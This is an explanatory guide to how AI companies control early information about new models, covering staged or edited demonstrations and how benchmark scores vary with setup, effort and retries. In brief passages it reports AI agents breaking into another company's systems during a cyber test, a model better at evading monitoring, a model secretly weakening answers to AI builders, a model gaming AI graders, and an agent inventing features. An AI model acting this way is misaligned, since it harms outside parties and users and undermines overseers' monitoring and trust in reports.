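# How outsiders learn about frontier AI progress through company-controlled channels

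## Who tells outsiders about a new AI model, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and releases are now often weeks apart. In the first days after a release, most of what the public hears about the model comes from its maker, through demonstrations, test scores, press briefings and long documents on safety tests. These channels are company-controlled because the company decides their content, timing or audience. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, gathered scores for 34 models from ten companies and noted that most scores at the frontier come from the companies. Independent checks followed weeks to months after release.

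Information can be accurate even when a company controls the channel. Companies have published some of the least flattering facts about their recent models in their own documents. But a reporter, investor or official who relies on such an account is relying on the company's choice of what to include, and rarely sees what it left out.

### What the company knows first

A company knows how it made its model but may not tell outsiders. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, it did not disclose their size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Without those facts, an outsider who sees a higher score cannot tell whether it came from a larger model, better data or practice on tasks that resemble the test.

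Outsiders also don't learn about setbacks unless the company chooses to describe them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company had stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer because AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. Some of the delayed runs were for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already working on before the public first got to use the model on 3 September.

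OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The result may well be right, but nobody without those tasks can repeat the test.

Finally, a company knows what its stronger models and settings can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give only vetted users access to their most capable configurations for cybersecurity work. The analyst firm Futurum Group concluded in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that what a business can buy is deliberately kept a step behind what the companies know their models can do.

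### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Agents' Last Exam, for example, consists of multistep professional work. The test setup is everything around the model: prompts, tools, number of tries, computing budget and scoring code. It can decide the result. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached 100% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 only with a special setup.

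A first-party result is a score that the model's maker measured and reported. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests of attempts to misuse the model for hacking. A third-party result comes from someone else. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same set of tests on many companies' models, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 62 points on its general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

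A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on resistance to misuse, health advice, false statements and deception. Early access means that the company lets people it chooses use a model before its public release. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026) that some early users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops. An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and not publish it before a set time. For example, a reporter who gets the launch post on Monday might promise not to publish anything about it until ten o'clock on Wednesday.

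### The order of a release

Staff use a new model first. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a reading of the models' system card, that OpenAI had been using both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol internally, under controls similar to those it places on customers.

Confidential testing by chosen outsiders comes next. The GPT-6 Astra card carries the date of the launch and already contains findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Both must therefore have had some form of the model beforehand. (Some assessors now go further and work inside the companies.)

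Shortly before launch, the company briefs reporters and lets selected users try the model. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-standing goal of a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, had the launch materials in advance. Brockman also called the model a "generational leap" but left users to judge whether it was AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Marcus, a long-time critic of the industry's claims, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had got an advance look and skeptics had not.

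On launch day the company publishes the system card and a post with scores it has picked. The card is too long for most reporters to read before their first story is due. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) appeared on launch day, named OpenAI as its source, and attributed the company's claims properly, but did not test them.

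The first outside scores can now arrive on launch day, much sooner than the weeks or months Amin describes. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) showed that the model, billed as a "generational leap", scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's general index, though it made real gains in coding. But testers who publish at launch have usually needed the company's permission to start earlier. Where a company restricts access to a model, outside scores may not come at all. The Batch, for example, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 when it covered the launch.

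Outsiders learn of corrections last. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on launch day. Three days later, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize had since revised five metrics.

### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Artificial Analysis also published its first results that day, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Ten days later, Mowshowitz collected users' reactions and the outside scores available by then in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

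| Date | Who knew | What they knew | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November | OpenAI staff | How the models behaved in daily work; the full test results | Their own use and tests |
| Before 17 November | UK AI Security Institute | Misaligned behaviour that it had found itself | Its own tests, with access from OpenAI |
| Before 17 November | Early testers | Astra caught problems other models missed, but looped and abandoned tasks | Their own use of pre-release versions |
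| 17 November | The public | Prices, selected scores, safety tests | OpenAI's post and system card |
| 17 November, eight minutes after launch | Followers of the entrepreneur Matt Shumer | Shumer found the model basically unusable | Shumer, as 极客公园 reported |
| 17 November | Readers of outside tests | Second place overall, five points above GPT-6 Astra, no gain in coding | Artificial Analysis |
| 18 November | Readers of the technology press | OpenAI had changed the models substantially in the last three to four days | Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, as Keverenge reported |
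| 21 November | Readers of a specialist newsletter | By OpenAI's own tests, Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitoring | Mowshowitz, from the system card |
| 27 November | The same readers | Most user feedback was negative; several outside scores were at or near the top | Mowshowitz |

Sottiaux's remark on 18 November was a defence based on the belief that some reviewers had missed the late improvements. Outsiders could not check this, because only OpenAI knew what had changed, but it is plausible. One early tester's coding project had reportedly run for seven days without progress, and a test of that length must have begun before the final changes if it ended by launch. However, any favourable score or reassuring safety result that OpenAI obtained before those last days also described an earlier version. Feedback was still mostly negative ten days later, when anyone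 with a subscription could use the finished model, so the late changes can explain only part of the complaints. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded at launch that the company had "more work ahead" on making its models pleasant to work with.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it was "deploying externally" to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

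### What each audience needs, and how soon

Journalists need answers within hours. For each number, they have to know who measured it, on which version of the model and with what setup. They also have to know whether anyone outside the company has used the model. A reporter on 17 November who could wait for Artificial Analysis's results had a better story than the launch post offered. Those results showed that the model was stronger overall and cheaper per task, but had not improved on Artificial Analysis's coding index.

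Analysts have days or weeks, and they most need comparable results. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models improve needs scores from one unchanged test. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points in September but listed it at 57 in a November article, presumably because the firm had revised the index. Anyone who compared September's 61 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 would have seen a gain of one point, while the firm measured a gain of five. An investor cares more about cost. 极客公园 reported $4 per task for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable was running at its most expensive setting. Mowshowitz pointed out that with Fable one setting lower, the two models tied at 62. Researchers need the method in enough detail to run the test again.

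Before a model is released, policymakers need to know which dangerous abilities it has, which safeguards limit them, and what the company is running internally. A rule or defensive measure that arrives after the release may be too late. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. That is very little time for a ministry to warn hospitals or power companies, though OpenAI allowed some more by at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

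### Channels the company does not control

Leaks can reveal early what a company would prefer to keep quiet, but they are hard to check. On 18 November the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), cited unnamed sources who claimed that OpenAI's engineers had dropped Astra in their daily work for a fast version of Sol. OpenAI had said that many of its employees use Sol as their default. The two accounts overlap on what the staff were doing but differ on why, and an outsider cannot tell from the leak whether the engineers were disappointed with Astra or preferred a cheaper, faster tool.

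Staff who speak out under their own names can describe decisions and abandoned projects that no test of the finished model would reveal, and readers can consider their track records. But each of them saw only one part of the company, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement or own company shares.

Court filings are good evidence of what a company knew and when, because they can include messages that the writers never expected outsiders to read. But the filings usually come long after the model's release and cover only what is in dispute. A complaint is also one side's allegation until a court rules on it.

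Users' experience is the largest and quickest of these channels. It shows how a model behaves on real work, which benchmark scores often miss. 极客公园 reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who is usually patient with new models, called GPT-6.2 Astra very unstable and odd. Some users also run small tests that anyone can repeat. On launch day, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compared drawings of a pelican on a bicycle from four OpenAI models at three levels of effort. User reports can't establish how common a behavior is, because the people who post are not a representative sample, and a bad week with a model is weak evidence about the best it can do.

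Users can also miss a hidden restriction that the company's own documents reveal. Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to people building advanced AI, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. After developers protested, Anthropic changed the model so that it either refuses openly or tells the user that a weaker model is answering.

### Two ways to be wrong

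An outsider can make the mistake of believing a false claim or dismissing a true one. The harms of believing false claims are more familiar. A business that treated "generational leap" as a measurement in September and moved its general work to GPT-6 Astra would have paid two and a half times as much per token for about the same score on Artificial Analysis' general index. A newspaper that repeats such claims loses its readers' trust, and a legislature may write rules for abilities that no model has while neglecting the harms of models already in use.

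Wrongly dismissing a model can look like good judgement for longer. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, and the research group Epoch placed it level with Claude Fable 5.2, but the early reviews in November gave skeptics ample reason to dismiss it. A forecaster who relied on those reviews would have underestimated how fast the models were improving, and a company that did so might have passed over a cheaper tool for scientific work.

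The stakes are higher when the claim is a warning. *Behold Mythos!* records that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on the dangers of its Mythos models as marketing, while security teams had been preparing since April for attacks that used AI. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had found two unknown software flaws during a test and used them in a working attack. If an official wrongly dismisses such a report as marketing, others lose weeks in which they could have repaired their systems.

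## Judging a demonstration

A demonstration shows an AI system doing a task, live or on video. If it is genuine, it proves that the system did the task at least once, which can be important news because it shows the task is possible. But an outsider learns very little from it about how often the system fails, how long it takes, what it costs or how much help people gave it.

### Google's Gemini video

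On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a model that works with images as well as text, with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A pair of hands draws and moves objects on a table while a voice, supposedly Gemini's, comments. The voice recognises a duck as the hands draw it. When the hands make a few gestures in silence, it immediately says that they are playing rock, paper, scissors. It also tracks a ball of paper under shuffled cups and corrects the order of sketches of the sun, Saturn and Earth. TechCrunch reported that the video reached a million views in about a day.

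Google made the Gemini video by filming a person's hands, then giving Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts. The voice in the video was a person reading those prompts aloud, so Gemini appeared to be watching live video and answering speech.

Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, published many of the actual exchanges the same day in *How it's Made* (2023). Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door when shown only a fist, and suggested the number two when shown two extended fingers. It named the game only when given all three gestures in one picture, with the prompt "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." The typed question about the planets included an instruction to consider the distance from the sun.

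The cup game needed the most preparation. Google's staff first explained the three positions in writing. They then gave two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the swapped cups and the ball's new position in the form "empty, ball, empty". Gemini completed the third swap in the same format. Chen added that it "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The video showed neither the preparation nor these mistakes.

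Google disclosed some editing. A line at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the law firm Kelley Drye. In the video's description, which viewers had to expand, Google wrote that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity" and linked to Chen's post. A viewer who read only these notices would have expected a real conversation with the pauses removed.

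When Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google about its Gemini demo video, a spokesperson said the company had made it "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes this from Olson's column.

Google defended the video to TechCrunch, saying that the outputs were real and that it had been open about the edits, and asked the outlet to remove the word "faked" from a headline. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, wrote that the video "illustrates what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. He also showed Gemini ordering the planets without the hint about the sun, though its instructions described it as an expert on planets. Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real", including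 the prompts and responses (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

Hsiao's defence was accurate about the responses, as far as anyone outside Google could tell. But the video left out prompts and hints that helped produce them, and it showed an interaction with Gemini that had not taken place. Vinyals's phrase "could look like" described the video better than "hands-on". Gemini had still worked out a game from a picture and a hint, so the video was not entirely fake.

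### Tasks that the company chose

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. At first only selected users could try it. In one video, Devin completed a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Developers who looked into the job objected that the customer had asked for setup instructions, not code, and that Devin seemed to be fixing errors in files it had written itself.

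Johno Whitaker, Isaac Flath, Hamel Husain and others at the company Answer.AI later spent a month using Devin and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In one success, Devin took an hour to move data from the note-taking service Notion into a spreadsheet, but needed only a few minutes of a person's attention. The team could not predict which tasks Devin would complete, even when a new one resembled an earlier success. One person spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes.

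Some of the failures would have looked fine on video. Devin produced a design theme for a web page that seemed to work until the tester tried to change it and found that it did nothing. The colours on the screen came from the default theme.

Cognition had published a figure that gave a fairer impression of Devin than its video did. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Answer.AI's success rate with Devin was 15%. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and Answer.AI tried only 20. But anyone who had given the benchmark result more weight than the video would have known to expect mostly failures.

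A second tester had less success at first. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024) spent $212 trying ten tasks at the company Liquid AI. Devin completed only the simplest and partly completed one other. Four months later, the same tester reported in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that the company had kept its subscription. The tester found Devin a poor substitute for an engineer, but worth paying for when users split up the work and expected Devin to do 30–50% of it.

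### How selection makes a weak system look strong

Suppose a system succeeds one time in ten, as Devin did for tuliren, and the company makes 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, all 20 fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the company has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show. This probability is the same whether it tries one task 20 times or tries 20 different tasks and shows one that worked.

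A clip chosen from many attempts hardly helps a viewer tell a strong system from a weak one. Suppose the strong system succeeds nine times in ten and the weak one succeeds one time in ten, and the viewer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. After seeing a single live attempt succeed, the viewer should be 90% confident that the system is the strong one. If the clip is the best of 20 attempts, the strong system would almost certainly have produced a success, but the weak one would have an 88% chance of producing one too. The viewer's confidence should then be 1/(1 + 0.88), or about 53%.

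Cuts in the video matter for the same reason. In one unbroken take, the weak system would complete all five tasks only once in 100,000 tries. If the company can stop the camera between tasks and let the system attempt each one up to 20 times, the chance of getting all five is slightly better than even.

Real attempts are not quite independent, because people who see a failure tend to reword the prompt, which can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. A system that cannot do a task at all will fail however often the company films it, so even a heavily selected clip is evidence that the system can do the task at least sometimes. Companies can also choose which benchmark results to publish, which leaves different signs of what was omitted.

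### Hidden operators

On 10 October 2024 Tesla let guests mingle with its humanoid Optimus robots at an event in Burbank, California. The robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit children and walk dogs. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that employees elsewhere controlled many of the robots' interactions, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Musk did not mention this on the webcast. The same people said the robots walked without outside control.

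One source blamed the schedule, saying Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software. At least one robot told a guest that it was "assisted by a human", so Tesla does not seem to have kept the arrangement strictly secret. But professional investors were in the audience. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote afterwards that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had thought. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management admitted being "fooled" but still saw potential in the product.

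Viewers can rarely tell by watching whether a robot is acting autonomously or being teleoperated. Fortune (2025) reported that when a video of Optimus practising martial arts appeared in October 2025, Musk described the movements as "AI, not tele-operated". His answer was clear, but it came from the company that makes the robot.

Many robot makers still don't say whether the robots in their demonstrations are acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked ten videos by six makers on 28 October 2026. Three videos, all by the company Figure, carried a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. A missing label does not prove that a person is controlling the robot. That same month, though, visitors to a New York park met an $89,000 humanoid from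 the carmaker Faraday Future that was under remote human control, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026).

### Edited output

In 2024, OpenAI gave a few film-makers early access to Sora, its video generator. The Toronto company Shy Kids used it to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Futurism noted that OpenAI presented the film without a disclaimer about extra editing.

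Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, described the work openly in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). Sora could not keep the balloon the same from one shot to the next, and sometimes gave it the wrong colour or a face, so the team recoloured it and erased the faces. Many clips came out in slow motion and had to be sped up. The team also sharpened every clip with other software and created one camera movement by cropping, because Sora did not produce it.

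Cederberg guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used. That may be too high, since the "hundreds" of 10-to-20-second clips Cederberg also mentioned would add up to less. The ratio also doesn't measure Sora's failures, because film-makers discard good footage too.

*Air Head* was still strong evidence of what skilled people could make with Sora. Three of them finished it in about two weeks, and all the images came from the model. TechRadar defended the film as incredible even with the editing. But viewers who thought Sora had produced it from a few prompts greatly overestimated how much control the tool offered.

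### When outsiders can try it themselves

Once a product is on sale, the easiest check is to repeat the demonstration. The Verge did this with Microsoft's holiday advertisement for its Copilot assistant in December 2025, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Made Another Copilot Ad Where Nothing Actually Works*. Copilot referred to buttons that did not exist and abandoned calculations halfway through. The smart-home screen in the advertisement belonged to a fictional company.

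In January 2026 the coding start-up Cursor announced that hundreds of AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. The company published a short video and more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew over 6 million views.

Two days after the announcement, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile into a program that runs. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and embedding-shapes found no version among the last 100 saved that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not pointed to a working version or explained how to run the browser. A week later, Goldman (2026) described the browser as buggy and incomplete in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents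 powered by OpenAI*, and quoted a Cursor engineer who would not yet replace Chrome with it. The article did not mention the failed builds.

embedding-shapes then tried to build a browser with AI, and succeeded. It took three days with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, and came to 20,000 lines of code. This demonstration held up. Willison downloaded the finished program, ran it on a personal blog and called the project "really impressive" in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). It did not confirm Cursor's claim that agents had worked for a week without human help, because a person was directing this one throughout. But anyone who had concluded from Cursor's broken code that AI agents could not build a browser was wrong within eleven days.

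### Ordinary marketing, and what the regulators decided

Advertisers routinely cut out waiting and mistakes, and few viewers expect otherwise, so some people think complaints about edited demonstrations are naive. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* answered this argument by saying that two wrongs don't make a right. TechCrunch was more accommodating, saying that nobody would have minded the Gemini video if Google had called it a stylized representation at the start.

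Editing seems harmless when viewers know what kind of film they are watching, and a concept film can be a fair way to explain a product. An edited film becomes misleading when the company offers it as evidence of what the product does now. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* shows that a post on X on launch day promoted the Gemini video as the best way to see the model's capabilities "in action".

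American advertising rules make a similar distinction. The US advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to regulate itself. In a decision on Apple, the NAD (2025) wrote that product demonstrations must be "truthful and accurate and supported by reliable testing". It judges an ad by its overall impression, and small print that contradicts the main message does not make the ad acceptable.

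NAD has not ruled on whether the Gemini video was misleading. It opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's speed and its responses to voice and video. Kelley Drye reported that Google agreed to show the video only together with the post that explained it, and that NAD closed the case without further analysis in September 2024, nine months after the video came out.

Apple's case ended similarly. Apple had run a commercial for a more capable version of its assistant Siri that was not yet available. It permanently withdrew the commercial during the inquiry, so NAD did not assess the demonstration in it. But NAD found that Apple had advertised several other AI features as "Available Now" before they were, and that a footnote about later updates was not enough. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but promised to comply.

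Buyers also sued Apple, which agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). Apple argued, among other things, that it had announced a gradual rollout and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. Because the case settled, no court ruled on these defences.

Government agencies have mostly pursued companies over specific promises, which are easier to test than a video. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, pursued Workado for advertising 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that scored 53% in testing. Loeb & Loeb nevertheless advise companies to treat demonstration videos as claims and to have lawyers review selected outputs and edited response times. Journalists shouldn't wait for a regulator, since neither video case produced a verdict and both ended long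 after the first stories.

### Questions for the company

Olson's question to Google shows how much asking directly can reveal. The table lists questions to ask about any demonstration, including those at early-access events that the company films. The sample answers are invented, but several of the weak ones resemble what companies have said.

| Question | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
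| How many takes did you make? | "Twelve. Nine failed, and here are the recordings." | "The outputs are real." |
| What did you cut or speed up? | The uncut recording, with a clock in view | "We shortened it for brevity." |
| What exactly did you give the model? | Every prompt, image, example and hint, in order | A few sample prompts |
| Did anyone steer the system or retouch its output? | A list of the parts that people controlled or changed | "It's powered by AI." |
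| Who chose the task, and how many others did you try? | "A customer chose it. We tried 15 and this was the hardest that worked." | "It's a real job." |
| Which version was it, and what did the run cost? | A version that outsiders can use, with the time and the bill | "It's a preview of what's coming." |
| Can I supply my own task? | "Yes, now, while you watch." | "We'll be widening access soon." |

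The last question is the most valuable, because the company has little room to select favorable results on a task it has not seen. One success is still weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails half the time will pass three tasks in a row one time in eight, but ten in a row only about once in a thousand. Writing down the tasks and the criteria for success beforehand also helps.

One of the test tasks should be impossible. Answer.AI unwittingly gave Devin such a task when it asked Devin to deploy software in a way that the hosting service did not support. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that did not exist. The tester should also use whatever the system produces, since just looking at it would not have exposed the theme that did nothing.

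A refusal does not show that the demonstration was staged, because the company may have good reasons for it, such as limited computing capacity or an unfinished safety check. A reporter can then describe exactly what the company released. For example, "Google published an edited video in which Gemini appears to follow a game" would have been accurate on the first day, before anyone knew about the still frames.

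## Checking how a benchmark score was produced

A company can't pick different tasks for its own model on a benchmark, as it can in a demonstration. But the score still depends on many choices that readers can't learn from the benchmark's name. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup and 70.3% without it, and both scores are correct.

### Why one model gets different scores

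One name can cover several versions of a model. Companies often test an early version, then change it to make it faster or cheaper before release. They can also test a setting that customers can't buy. After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised a hacking score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol.

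A score also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Current models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. More effort did not always help, as Astra scored higher with this reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort.

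A small open model called Qwen3.5-0.8B gives a more extreme example. With its "thinking" mode on, it scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. On 93% of them, it repeated itself until it reached its output limit. GPT-6 Astra then edited the model's internal numbers and raised the score to 48.1%, an apparent sixfold gain. But the unedited model scores 44–52% with thinking off, its default, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The edit had fixed the looping, but someone who saw only the sixfold gain would think the model had become much better at mathematics.

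Tools can change a score even more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. By the team's own measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without Schema and 95.4% with it. Part of the gain came from using a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

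Prompts can give away part of an answer, as Google's hint to Gemini about a game did. They can also leave out something the model needs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that tells the model to sort some records but doesn't say which order, even though only one is accepted.

The choice of questions matters even within one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize does not publish. Public questions may be easier, but a company can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Many test makers therefore keep a held-out set of questions that the developer does not see.

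Finally, a score depends on what counts as correct. A program may reject a good answer because it lacks a line break at the end. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Many benchmarks use another AI model as the grader, and Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it found major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flawed tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, both coding benchmarks, and changed the ranking of the models. The 25.7% is a rough estimate. When the team compared the agent's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with repairs the maintainers had proposed, the agent had caught 14 of 21 known problems, and only 58% of its findings closely matched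 a known problem. Some of the other findings were real flaws that the maintainers had missed.

### One try, several tries and a vote

Single-try accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right with one attempt each. Success in k tries, often written pass@k, is the share it gets right at least once in k attempts. With majority voting, the model answers each question many times, and only its most common answer counts.

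Suppose a model has a 25% chance of getting any question right on each try, and its tries are independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.75^4, or about 32%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in four tries is about 68%. A company could honestly publish either 25% or 68% as the model's score.

The gain from extra tries is usually smaller in practice, because some questions are much harder than others. A model that always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest will score 25% however often it tries. Most models fall between this case and one where every question is equally hard. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved about 9% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath on one try, 17% in four tries and 20% in eight. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, four tries would have given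 about 32%.

Readers can also work backwards from a published score. Willison noted that OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra included 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse-engineering compiled software. If the attempts were independent, the model's accuracy on a single attempt could have been as low as 70%, because a model that fails 30% of the time fails four times in a row about 0.8% of the time. If the extra attempts solved no additional tasks, it could have been as high as 99.2%.

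Counting a problem as solved if any of several tries succeeds is fair when something, such as a proof checker, can recognise the right answer. It is also the right measure for many attacks, since a hacker may need only one success. But it overstates how useful a model is to someone who has to pick the one good answer out of four.

Majority voting does not need anyone to recognise the right answer, but it can raise or lower a score. If a model gets a question right 25% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many tries will almost always pick the right answer. If it instead gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick that one.

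### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Other models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it built the benchmark with money from OpenAI. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10%. In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

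Models have since far exceeded both scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But the o3 case is still useful because people on both sides offered explanations that an outsider can check.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch's score of 10%. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Epoch used 290 private problems, so the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.5 points either way. With the same number of problems, the margin for OpenAI's score would be 5 points. OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, which would widen its margin to about 6 points. Even then, the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference between the two scores,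 and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

Epoch suggested that the different sets of problems might explain why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Harder new problems could explain part of the gap. However, 25% of the 180 older problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, those 45 would make up 15.5% of it even if o3 failed every new problem. The different sets can therefore explain the full drop only if Epoch had removed or changed many of the problems that o3 had solved.

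Epoch also suggested that OpenAI had used a better test setup or more computing power. There is good evidence that it used more computing power. When OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, announced the score, he said o3 had reached it with "aggressive" computing settings. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result. Most people, however, remembered the 25%.

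The released model was also different. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that every version on sale was smaller than the one it tested, and that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, and said its benchmark scores might differ as a result.

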